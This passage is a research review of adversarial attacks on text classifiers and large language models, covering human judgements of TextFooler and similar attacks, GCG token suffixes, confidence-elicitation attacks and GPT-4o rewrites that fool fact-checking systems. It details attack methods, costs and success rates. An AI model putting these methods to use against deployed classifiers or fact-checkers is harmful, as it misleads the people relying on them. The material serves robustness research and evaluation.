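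On MR, TextFooler's average rating was 3.37, or 0.59 when rescaled to 0–1. Its developers reported 0.91 in their own test. The two tests used different victim models, but the wording of the question probably affected the scores more. Morris and colleagues argue that people call two sentences "similar" when they share most of their words, even if they mean different things.

Workers also judged whether single MR sentences were real or computer-altered. They called 57% of TextFooler's sentences altered, and 19% of the originals. Overall they were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Some of the altered texts contained grammatical errors that people rarely make. LanguageTool, an automatic grammar checker, found a plural after "a", as in "a grates, lanky flick", 294 times in the altered texts and 20 times in the originals.

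Morris and colleagues then built a stricter version of TextFooler. They asked workers to rate first word pairs and then altered texts produced at several similarity thresholds, to find the point at which people agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. This gave a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between whole texts, measured with a BERT-based encoder. The stricter version also rejects any altered text in which LanguageTool finds an error that was not in the original.

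| Dataset | Meaning preserved (1–5), before | After | Success rate, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Removing the word-similarity threshold raised the attack's success rate on MR the most, from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing the sentence-similarity threshold raised it to 28.7%, and removing the grammar check raised it to 11.6%.

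Morris and colleagues conclude that classifiers are fairly robust to synonym substitution when the attack must preserve meaning and grammar. The low success rates probably exaggerate that robustness, because a threshold strict enough to make the average text acceptable also rejects many good texts. If readers accepted even a quarter of the original TextFooler's successes on MR, it would have acceptable attacks for about 22% of sentences, twice the strict version's success rate.

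From the 9,595 training sentences in MR, TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples, while the strict version, whose texts were better, produced only 825. Neither set made BERT significantly more robust over five training runs. Jin and colleagues had reported an improvement, but Morris and colleagues suggest it may have come from a single lucky run.

### Nine attacks and 378 readers

Most of the human tests run by attack developers involved very few people. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, reviewed 15 papers that introduced attacks. Three had no human test, and they list eight with six raters or fewer. Their own study had 378 participants, about half of them paid through a crowdsourcing site. It tested nine query-based attacks on DistilBERT, using reviews of up to 50 words from IMDB, MR and Yelp. They left out HotFlip because it did not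 work with recent BERT-based models.

Each participant first saw five altered and five original texts, one at a time, and answered questions about sentiment, grammar, clarity and whether a computer had altered the text. They then saw four more altered texts and tried to pick out the changed words. Finally, they compared those four with their originals and rated from 1 to 4 how well the meaning was preserved.

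Participants gave the original label to 71.86% of altered texts and 88.78% of unaltered ones. They judged 60.33% of the altered texts to be computer-altered, but also 21.43% of the unaltered ones. They found 52.38% of the changed words when they knew how many there were.

In the table below, FGA and IGA are genetic attacks, Kuleshov is an early greedy attack named after its first author, and CLARE uses a masked language model to replace or insert words.

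| Attack | Source of substitutes | Search | Original label | Judged altered | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | embedding table | genetic | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | embedding table | greedy | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | embedding table | greedy | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| FGA | embedding table | genetic | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | WordNet | greedy | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
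| BERT-Attack | masked language model | greedy | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| Particle swarm | HowNet | swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | masked language model | greedy | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.7 |
| CLARE | masked language model | greedy | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.7 |

TextFooler's 85.9% is close to the figure for unaltered texts, so this study supports Jin and colleagues' claim that TextFooler's altered sentences usually keep their label, but not their claims about meaning and natural wording. BAE's texts were among the least suspicious, but readers gave them the original label only slightly more often than chance.

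The suspicion figures are probably higher than they would be in normal use, because Dyrmishi and colleagues deliberately included texts with up to 40% of their words changed. FGA and IGA change at most 20%, which gives them an advantage on suspicion. Validity did not depend on the share of words changed, so the label figures are more reliable.

The grammar results are strange. Participants apparently reported errors more often in texts they thought a person had written, and less often in texts with more changed words. CLARE had the most errors when readers saw only the altered texts, but the fewest new errors when they also saw the originals. BERT-Attack showed the reverse pattern. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that grammar does not explain readers' suspicion, but a coding mistake would explain these results more simply. The questionnaire asked whether the text *respected* grammar rules,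 so "yes" meant no errors. If the analysis counted "yes" as an error, the true results are the opposite of the published ones, and bad grammar does make readers suspicious.

### AdvGLUE: nine in ten examples rejected

The least favorable results come from Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), whose paper *Adversarial GLUE* introduced the AdvGLUE collection. They applied 14 attack methods to five tasks, including sentiment, paraphrase detection and sentence-pair inference. They kept texts that fooled BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models, dropped word-level examples with more than 15% of their words changed, and asked five annotators to label the rest. Only about 10% of the generated examples received at least four votes for the original label.

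The voting rule is strict, but it cannot account for the whole gap between this figure and the 72% in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study. If each annotator independently chose the original label with probability 0.72, the chance of at least four votes out of five would be

0.72⁵ + 5 × 0.72⁴ × 0.28 = 0.57.

Harder tasks may explain some of the rest. The requirement to fool every model may also have selected bad examples, because when an edit changes a text's correct label, a good classifier should change its prediction too, and that is counted as being fooled.

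The remaining examples still expose real faults. ELECTRA, a transformer, averaged 93.16 on the ordinary tasks and 41.69 on AdvGLUE. Word-level attacks supplied 2,546 of the 4,978 texts, and the rest came from sentence-level changes and human-written examples, so the drop is not due to word-level attacks alone.

### Does quality depend on access?

The nine attacks in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study all had the same kind of access, but their validity ranged from 55% to 88%. The four attacks that took substitutes from an embedding table had the highest validity, whether they used greedy or genetic search. This suggests that the source of substitutes matters more than the search method, although the attacks also had different constraints.

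Morris and colleagues tested the search method more directly by running greedy and genetic search under the same strict constraints. Workers rated meaning preservation at 4.06 for greedy search and 4.11 for genetic search, and spotted altered sentences with 58.8% and 56.9% accuracy, respectively. Genetic search used about 4,430 queries per text, compared with 27 for greedy search. Such strict constraints limit how much the text can differ in quality between searches. The study has no worker ratings comparing the two under looser constraints.

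In Hou and colleagues' test, which fits the same pattern, readers rejected most of the texts from both TextGrad and BAE. Both attacks take their substitutes from a masked language model, though only TextGrad uses the victim model's gradients.

The main reason to expect better text from gradient-based attacks is the fluency term in the objectives of GBDA and TextGrad. In one example from Guo and colleagues, GBDA without its fluency term altered a report on the computer market to include "worldwide pensions expected to doublearound". With the term, it produced "the number of personal consumers worldwide is expected to double". The fluency term removed the broken words, but the meaning still changed. The classifier changed its label from Science to Business, which is a reasonable label for a story about consumers.

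This advantage does not require access to the victim, because the fluency score comes from the attacker's own language model. A query-based attack can use the same model to reject clumsy candidates before submitting them, or to choose the most fluent of several successful texts. With the victim's gradient, an attack can optimize for fluency and misclassification together, which may take fewer attempts to find a good text. None of these studies asked readers to compare gradient-based and query-based search with the same substitutes and constraints, so it is still unknown whether using the gradient produces better text. TextGrad and the greedy baseline from Hou and colleagues share a list of candidates, so asking people to label the output of both would be a good test.

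### What the automatic measures miss

Sentence-encoder similarity may mostly reflect how many words have changed. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, the share of changed words accounted for 94% of the variation in similarity for tasks with single texts and 97% for tasks with sentence pairs. If the encoder's score can be predicted almost entirely from a word count, it adds little information about whether the substitutes were good, although Jin and colleagues take the link as a sign that both measures are useful. These figures come from averages over whole experiments, so the link may be weaker for individual texts.

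The encoder is also less sensitive on short texts. Removing TextFooler's similarity filter clearly lowered average similarity on MR, but only from 0.45 to 0.44 on SNLI, whose sentences are much shorter.

Perplexity has a different weakness. It ignores the original text, so the fluent antonyms that masked language models sometimes produce score well. Average perplexity can also be misleading. If nine texts have a perplexity of 100 and one has 5,000, the mean is 590, which isn't close to any of the ten values.

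An attack can inflate its evaluation score by optimising a similar measure. Suppose a language model's score for a text is the sum of the text's true awkwardness and the model's error, which are independent and each have a standard deviation of 1. An attack that picks the best-scoring of 20 texts will improve the score by about 2.6 on average. Half of that comes from choosing better text and half from choosing texts with favourable model errors. An evaluation with a second model that makes the same errors would report the full 2.6, while readers would see an improvement of only 1.3. TextGrad's perplexity figures carry this risk because related models chose and scored the texts. GBDA's similarity check is more independent because the attack optimises BERTScore and the evaluation uses a different encoder.

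Researchers disagree about whether grammar checkers can replace human judges. Morris and colleagues prefer checkers because grammar follows rules. Dyrmishi and colleagues reject them because LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7% of altered texts, while readers said 40.6% contained new ones. A checker can catch "a grates", but TextFooler's change of "clever bits" to "clever smithereens" is grammatical.

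### Language models as judges

Some recent studies use a language model instead of human readers to judge altered texts. The closest test of how well this works is in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026). Its attacks try to make language models state falsehoods rather than to fool classifiers, but they also have to preserve the original meaning. Two people and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite used the same instructions to judge whether 150 altered texts kept that meaning.

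The study measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The model's kappa was 0.680 with one person and 0.639 with the other, and the two people's kappa with each other was 0.634. The model therefore agreed with each person about as well as the two people agreed with each other, though two people are a small sample. If "yes" and "no" were equally common, a kappa of 0.64 would mean agreement on 82% of texts.

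*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a stricter standard. The test leaves out one human annotator at a time and checks whether the model matches the remaining annotators at least as well as the omitted annotator did. The model passes if it does so for at least half of the annotators. The test needs at least three annotators, so the hallucination study could not have used it.

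Similar overall accuracy is weaker evidence than agreement on individual texts. GPT-4o and the volunteers in the LBA experiments had similar accuracy on altered MR reviews, but they labelled different sets of texts. Even on the same reviews, two judges who were each right 70% of the time would agree on only 40% of them if they never got the same one wrong.

An attack can also fool a language model used to judge the altered texts. The judge would then reject a valid adversarial example and make the victim look more robust than it is. This is most likely when the judge and the victim are similar models. A developer can check for it by asking people to label a sample of the rejected texts.

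## Large language models used as classifiers

A developer can make a classifier from a language model with billions of parameters by fine-tuning it on labelled examples, as with BERT, or by describing the task in a prompt and reading the label from the reply. The developer of a fine-tuned model has its weights and can run any of the attacks described so far. A prompted model often runs on another company's computers, and its reply may contain only the label. Label-only attacks such as PivotAttack and the LBA method of Guo and colleagues can fool both kinds of classifier, at least those with up to 7 billion parameters.

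### What a larger victim costs

*Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) uses a standard estimate in which a forward pass takes 2 arithmetic operations per parameter for each token and a backward pass takes 4. The compute needed for both gradients and queries therefore grows in proportion to the number of parameters in the victim model. If a processor sustains 100 trillion operations a second, an attack that needs the equivalent of 1,000 forward passes on a 300-token text would take about 0.7 seconds on BERT (110 million parameters) and 42 seconds on a model with 7 billion parameters.

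Memory is a bigger problem for gradients. In a forward pass, the processor can discard each layer's intermediate results once the next layer has used them, but a backward pass needs the results from every layer. For a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters and a 300-token text, these results take up very roughly 2 gigabytes instead of less than 0.1, on top of 14 gigabytes for the weights. This is manageable for one text at a time, but TextGrad uses 20 texts at each step, and storing the results for all of them at once would take about 40 gigabytes.

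Customers of a hosted model pay by the token. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, at $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, a query with a 100-token prompt and a one-word answer would cost about a twentieth of a cent. A 100-token answer would make the query cost about four times as much, so the number of queries alone is a poor measure of the total cost.

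### Shortlisting by gradient, choosing by query

Howe and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same data. Their main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds ten tokens to the end of a text and improves them over several rounds.

Each round starts with one forward and one backward pass. GCG uses HotFlip's estimate to list the 256 most promising replacements at each of the ten positions. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, this narrows about 500,000 possible single replacements to 2,560. GCG then picks 128 of these at random, runs each resulting text through the model and keeps the best one. The gradient step takes about 2% of the computation, equivalent to 3 forward passes out of 131, and the 128 queries take the rest.

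On IMDB film reviews, ten rounds of GCG fooled the smallest model almost 100% of the time and the largest less than 20% of the time. Larger size protected models less reliably on other tasks. In spam detection, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the task was to identify the longer of two words.

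Howe and colleagues' baseline attack also adds ten tokens, but it draws them all at random and tries again until the label flips or it has made 1,280 attempts. Ten rounds of GCG take the equivalent of 1,310 forward passes, so the two attacks had almost the same computing budget on IMDB and spam. The random attack's success rate also tended to fall as models grew, and the trend was similarly noisy. In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk about this research, one of the researchers calls the random attack "really stupid" but says it works surprisingly well on some models.

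As in the HotFlip experiments, random guessing is too weak a baseline to show how much the gradient helps. GCG builds on its best text from each round, whereas the random attack starts again every time. A better control would be GCG without the gradient, which would test 128 random single replacements per round and keep the best. It would need 128 forward passes per round instead of GCG's 131.

The gradient attack, GCG, was more useful for adversarial training than the random-token attack. After five rounds of training on GCG's texts, GCG's success rate on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20%. Training on random-token texts only reduced GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, and helped large models even less. Training on GCG's texts also protected models against BEAST, a beam search that needs no gradients, but it did not reliably protect models of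 any size when GCG put its tokens at the start of the text instead of the end. For a model of a given size, doubling the computation used for adversarial training increased the computation the attacker needed by less than a factor of two.

These attacks are not designed to produce natural-looking text. In one example, GCG added a string containing "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick wretched" to the end of an ordinary work email. In the post *does robustness improve with scale*, the researchers point out that a spam email is still spam with a few tokens added. That argument is fair for spam but weaker for sentiment. In a variant that put the tokens near the end of a favourable review, GCG inserted "badly" and "Built production" beside the word "masterpiece". Howe and colleagues checked a random sample by hand and assumed that the attack left the correct labels unchanged. Their success rates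 are therefore not comparable with those of TextFooler or TextGrad, which have to replace words already in the text.

### Swapping synonyms by gradient

In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) attacked fine-tuned versions of Google's T5 and Meta's OPT and Llama with a gradient attack that swaps words. The attack uses gradients to pick influential words and filters the possible substitutes by similarity. It then runs each candidate text through the model and keeps the one whose internal representation moves furthest along the gradient.

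| Model | Parameters | Success on IMDB | Words changed on IMDB | Success on AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 60 million | 84.9% | 9.3% | 58.1% |
| T5 | 3 billion | 64.4% | 14.1% | 21.0% |
| OPT | 125 million | 23.0% | 3.7% | 25.9% |
| OPT | 13 billion | 15.0% | 6.7% | 18.1% |
| Llama | 7 billion | 13.5% | 8.2% | 21.6% |
| Llama | 13 billion | 13.0% | 8.8% | 17.7% |

Larger models usually resisted attacks better, but on SST-2 the attack success rate against T5 rose from 73% at 60 million parameters to 94% at 770 million. The table leaves out the largest T5 (11 billion parameters) because the paper gives two different success rates for it on IMDB, 66.0% and 47.5%.

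On IMDB, a model's family affected the attack's success rate more than its size did. Yang and colleagues conclude that OPT and Llama, which generate text with a single network, are more robust than T5, which uses one network to process the input and another to generate the output. But the attack may have been worse at finding weaknesses in OPT and Llama. Adding a classification layer to the smallest OPT raised the success rate on IMDB from 23.0% to 31.5%, and Yang and colleagues suggest that the layer makes the best direction of attack easier to find. They did not try a query-based attack with the same substitutes, which would have shown whether the low success rates came from robust models or a weak attack.

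The poor quality of the altered text also makes the results hard to interpret. In a restaurant review, the attack changed "Waitress messed up 2 orders" to "Waitress eventhough up 2 orders". Howe and colleagues criticise it for sometimes damaging texts so badly that the correct label is unclear.

Storing a 770-million-parameter T5 at lower precision hardly affected the attack, which succeeded 82.1% of the time with 16-bit weights, 83.1% with 8-bit weights and 81.3% with 4-bit weights. This is useful to developers with limited memory, because a 4-bit copy takes about a quarter of the memory of a 16-bit one. However, Yang and colleagues attacked each version separately, so it's unknown whether texts made on the 4-bit copy would fool the 16-bit model equally often.

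### Asking the model how sure it is

If a prompted model returns only a label, the attacker can also ask for its confidence. *Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) turns the answers into a score for a word-substitution attack.

For sentiment and news topics, the attack prompts the model for 20 guesses at the label, then for a confidence rating for each guess on a five-step scale from "lowest" (1 point) to "highest" (5 points). Suppose the model returned only three guesses: "positive" twice with high confidence and "negative" once with low confidence. "Positive" would get 4 + 4 = 8 points and "negative" 2, so the score for "positive" would be about 80%, since the actual formula also adds small constants.

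The attack then works much like TextFooler with a random word order. It tries synonyms for up to five words and keeps a swap if it lowers the model's stated confidence in the current label. This confidence only needs to fall as the text gets closer to being misclassified, so the attack can work even when it is inaccurate. On SST-2, the stated confidence of Llama 3 8B differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 13 percentage points.

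Formento and colleagues compared this with TextHoaxer and SSPAttack, two label-only attacks that use a random start. The table shows results on Llama 3.

| Attack | Success on SST-2 | Queries, successes only | Queries, all attempts | Success on AG News | Queries, successes only | Queries, all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextHoaxer | 8.4% | 171 | 25 | 19.4% | 100 | 24 |
| SSPAttack | 9.7% | 83 | 11 | 26.7% | 153 | 43 |
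| Confidence elicitation | 19.7% | 26 | 22 | 30.7% | 42 | 43 |

Confidence elicitation also had the highest success rate against Mistral, a model with 7 billion parameters, though on SST-2 its rate was only slightly higher than TextHoaxer's (17.9% compared with 16.1%). Llama 3 labelled only 62% of AG News articles correctly even when they were unaltered.

Formento and colleagues emphasise the low number of queries in successful attacks, but failed attacks also use queries. Dividing the average number of queries per attempt by the success rate gives the number of queries per success. On SST-2, this is about 110 for confidence elicitation, 114 for SSPAttack and 296 for TextHoaxer. On AG News, it is 139, 163 and 125. The main benefit of confidence elicitation is therefore that it works on more texts, rather than that it needs fewer queries per success.

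Each query also takes more time and money, because the model has to write 20 guesses and 20 confidence levels. Attacking 500 SST-2 sentences on one graphics processor took 17.5 hours, compared with 6.5 for TextHoaxer and 23.2 for SSPAttack. If the two prompts came to 400 tokens and the replies to 100, one score from GPT-4o would cost about a third of a cent, or seven times as much as a one-word label. For most purposes, it looks better to ask for a single guess and a confidence between 0 and 1. With Llama 3, this cut the time to 5.2 hours, and the attack still succeeded 16.7% of the time.

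The altered texts were about as good as TextHoaxer's. On SST-2, their average similarity to the original was 0.88, compared with 0.89 for TextHoaxer, and their perplexity was 111, compared with 113. The wording was still odd. For example, Llama 3 stopped classifying one review as positive when "a refreshingly serious look at young women" became "a blithely serious heed at young women".

The attacks succeeded less often against GPT-4o. On SST-2, confidence elicitation flipped 14 of the 96 labels that GPT-4o had got right, while SSPAttack flipped 5 of 94. On AG News, the figures were 8 of 87 and 1 of 88. A stronger version of confidence elicitation first ranked words by how much deleting each one changed the model's stated confidence, much as TextFooler does with scores, and then tried more words and substitutes. It flipped 27 of 95 labels on SST-2 and 13 of 88 on AG News, but its successful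 attacks on AG News took an average of 412 queries.

Formento and colleagues assume, as the developers of earlier label-only attacks did, that commercial services hide their scores, but OpenAI's API offered token probabilities for GPT-4o as an option. Llama 3 and Mistral are open models, so anyone can read their probabilities. The paper doesn't report running the same search with the real probabilities, which would have shown how much information is lost by using the model's stated confidence instead.

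### Rewriting whole sentences

An attacker can also have a language model rewrite the text. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) uses GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B as both classifiers and attackers on tasks that include spam and fake news detection.

Bethany and colleagues used GPT-4o to rewrite 500 political claims and submitted the results to four fact-checking systems, which look for evidence and then call each claim true or false. Even the developer of such a system can't run a gradient attack through all of it, because a web search has no derivative. The attacker saw only the verdict and had at most 10 queries per claim. In one version of the attack, GPT-4o revised its approach after each failure, while in the other it kept rewriting with the same instructions.

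| System | Accuracy before | Success with feedback | Success without feedback | Best older attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifact | 82.4% | 40.3% | 35.9% | 2.2% |
| ICL | 71.2% | 30.4% | 20.1% | 3.9% |
| Perplexity | 86.2% | 20.0% | 14.6% | 1.2% |
| ClaimBuster | 61.0% | 97.0% | 95.0% | 26.6% |

The 97% attack success rate against ClaimBuster is weak evidence of how well the system judges claims. ClaimBuster is an older system that matches claims by their wording, and Bethany and colleagues counted "not enough information" as a wrong answer, so a rewrite could succeed just by making the claim hard to look up.

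The last column gives the best result from TextFooler, TextBugger, DeepWordBug and CLARE. These attacks need scores, so Bethany and colleagues ran them on a local RoBERTa classifier, also with 10 queries each. Ten queries are too few for TextFooler even to rank the words of a typical claim. Bethany and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, but argue from the results without feedback that most of the gap comes from rewriting. Those results don't establish this, because the version without feedback could still try up to 10 rewrites on the real system. A label-only word attack with the same 10 queries would be a fairer baseline.

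Repeated attempts may also succeed by luck, because search results and language models' answers can vary between runs. If a system had an independent 3% chance of misjudging a claim on each attempt, ten attempts would produce at least one error 26% of the time. Submitting each original claim ten times would measure this effect, but the experiments did not include that test.

Some rewrites may also have changed the correct answer. The successful ones used more hedging words, such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially". If a mayor did not cut the school budget, "The mayor cut the school budget" is false, but "The mayor reportedly cut the school budget" may be true. Bethany and colleagues used GPT-4o and two automatic similarity measures to check that each rewrite kept its meaning. They set the similarity thresholds using human judgements of 200 other pairs of claims, but no human judged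 the successful rewrites.

The attack cost $0.30 to $0.50 per claim and took 45 to 90 seconds. If failures cost about the same as successes, each success cost roughly $0.75 to $1.25 against Verifact and $1.50 to $2.50 against Perplexity. Between 60% and 75% of the successes came in the first four attempts.

Simplifying the claims with GPT-4o before checking them was a partial defence, reducing the attack's success rate from 40.3% to 20.8% on Verifact and from 30.4% to 10.6% on ICL.

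### Why the share of changed words stops working

The perturbation rate is nearly useless for measuring the quality of rewritten sentences. Rewriting "The committee rejected the bill" as "The bill was rejected by the committee" keeps the meaning but changes the word in four of the first five positions and adds two words at the end. A 10% limit on changed words, like the one in the OASIS experiments, would rule out almost every rewrite, including those that keep the meaning.

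The results are no better when measured by character edits. On the three newer systems, successful rewrites differed from the original claims by an average of 83 to 86 single-character edits, and the original claims averaged only 103 characters.

Perplexity can also mislead in this comparison. Word substitution usually raises it, but the successful rewrites on those systems averaged between 73 and 101, compared with 207 for the original claims. Language models tend to assign low perplexity to text written by other language models, so a low score doesn't mean a reader would prefer the rewrite. The rewrites were harder to read, at about college level, compared with about eighth-grade level for the originals.

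To compare rewriting and word substitution fairly, researchers would need to test both attacks on the same victim model with the same number of queries, then have people label the resulting texts without seeing the originals. For fact checking, the labelers would also need to see the evidence.
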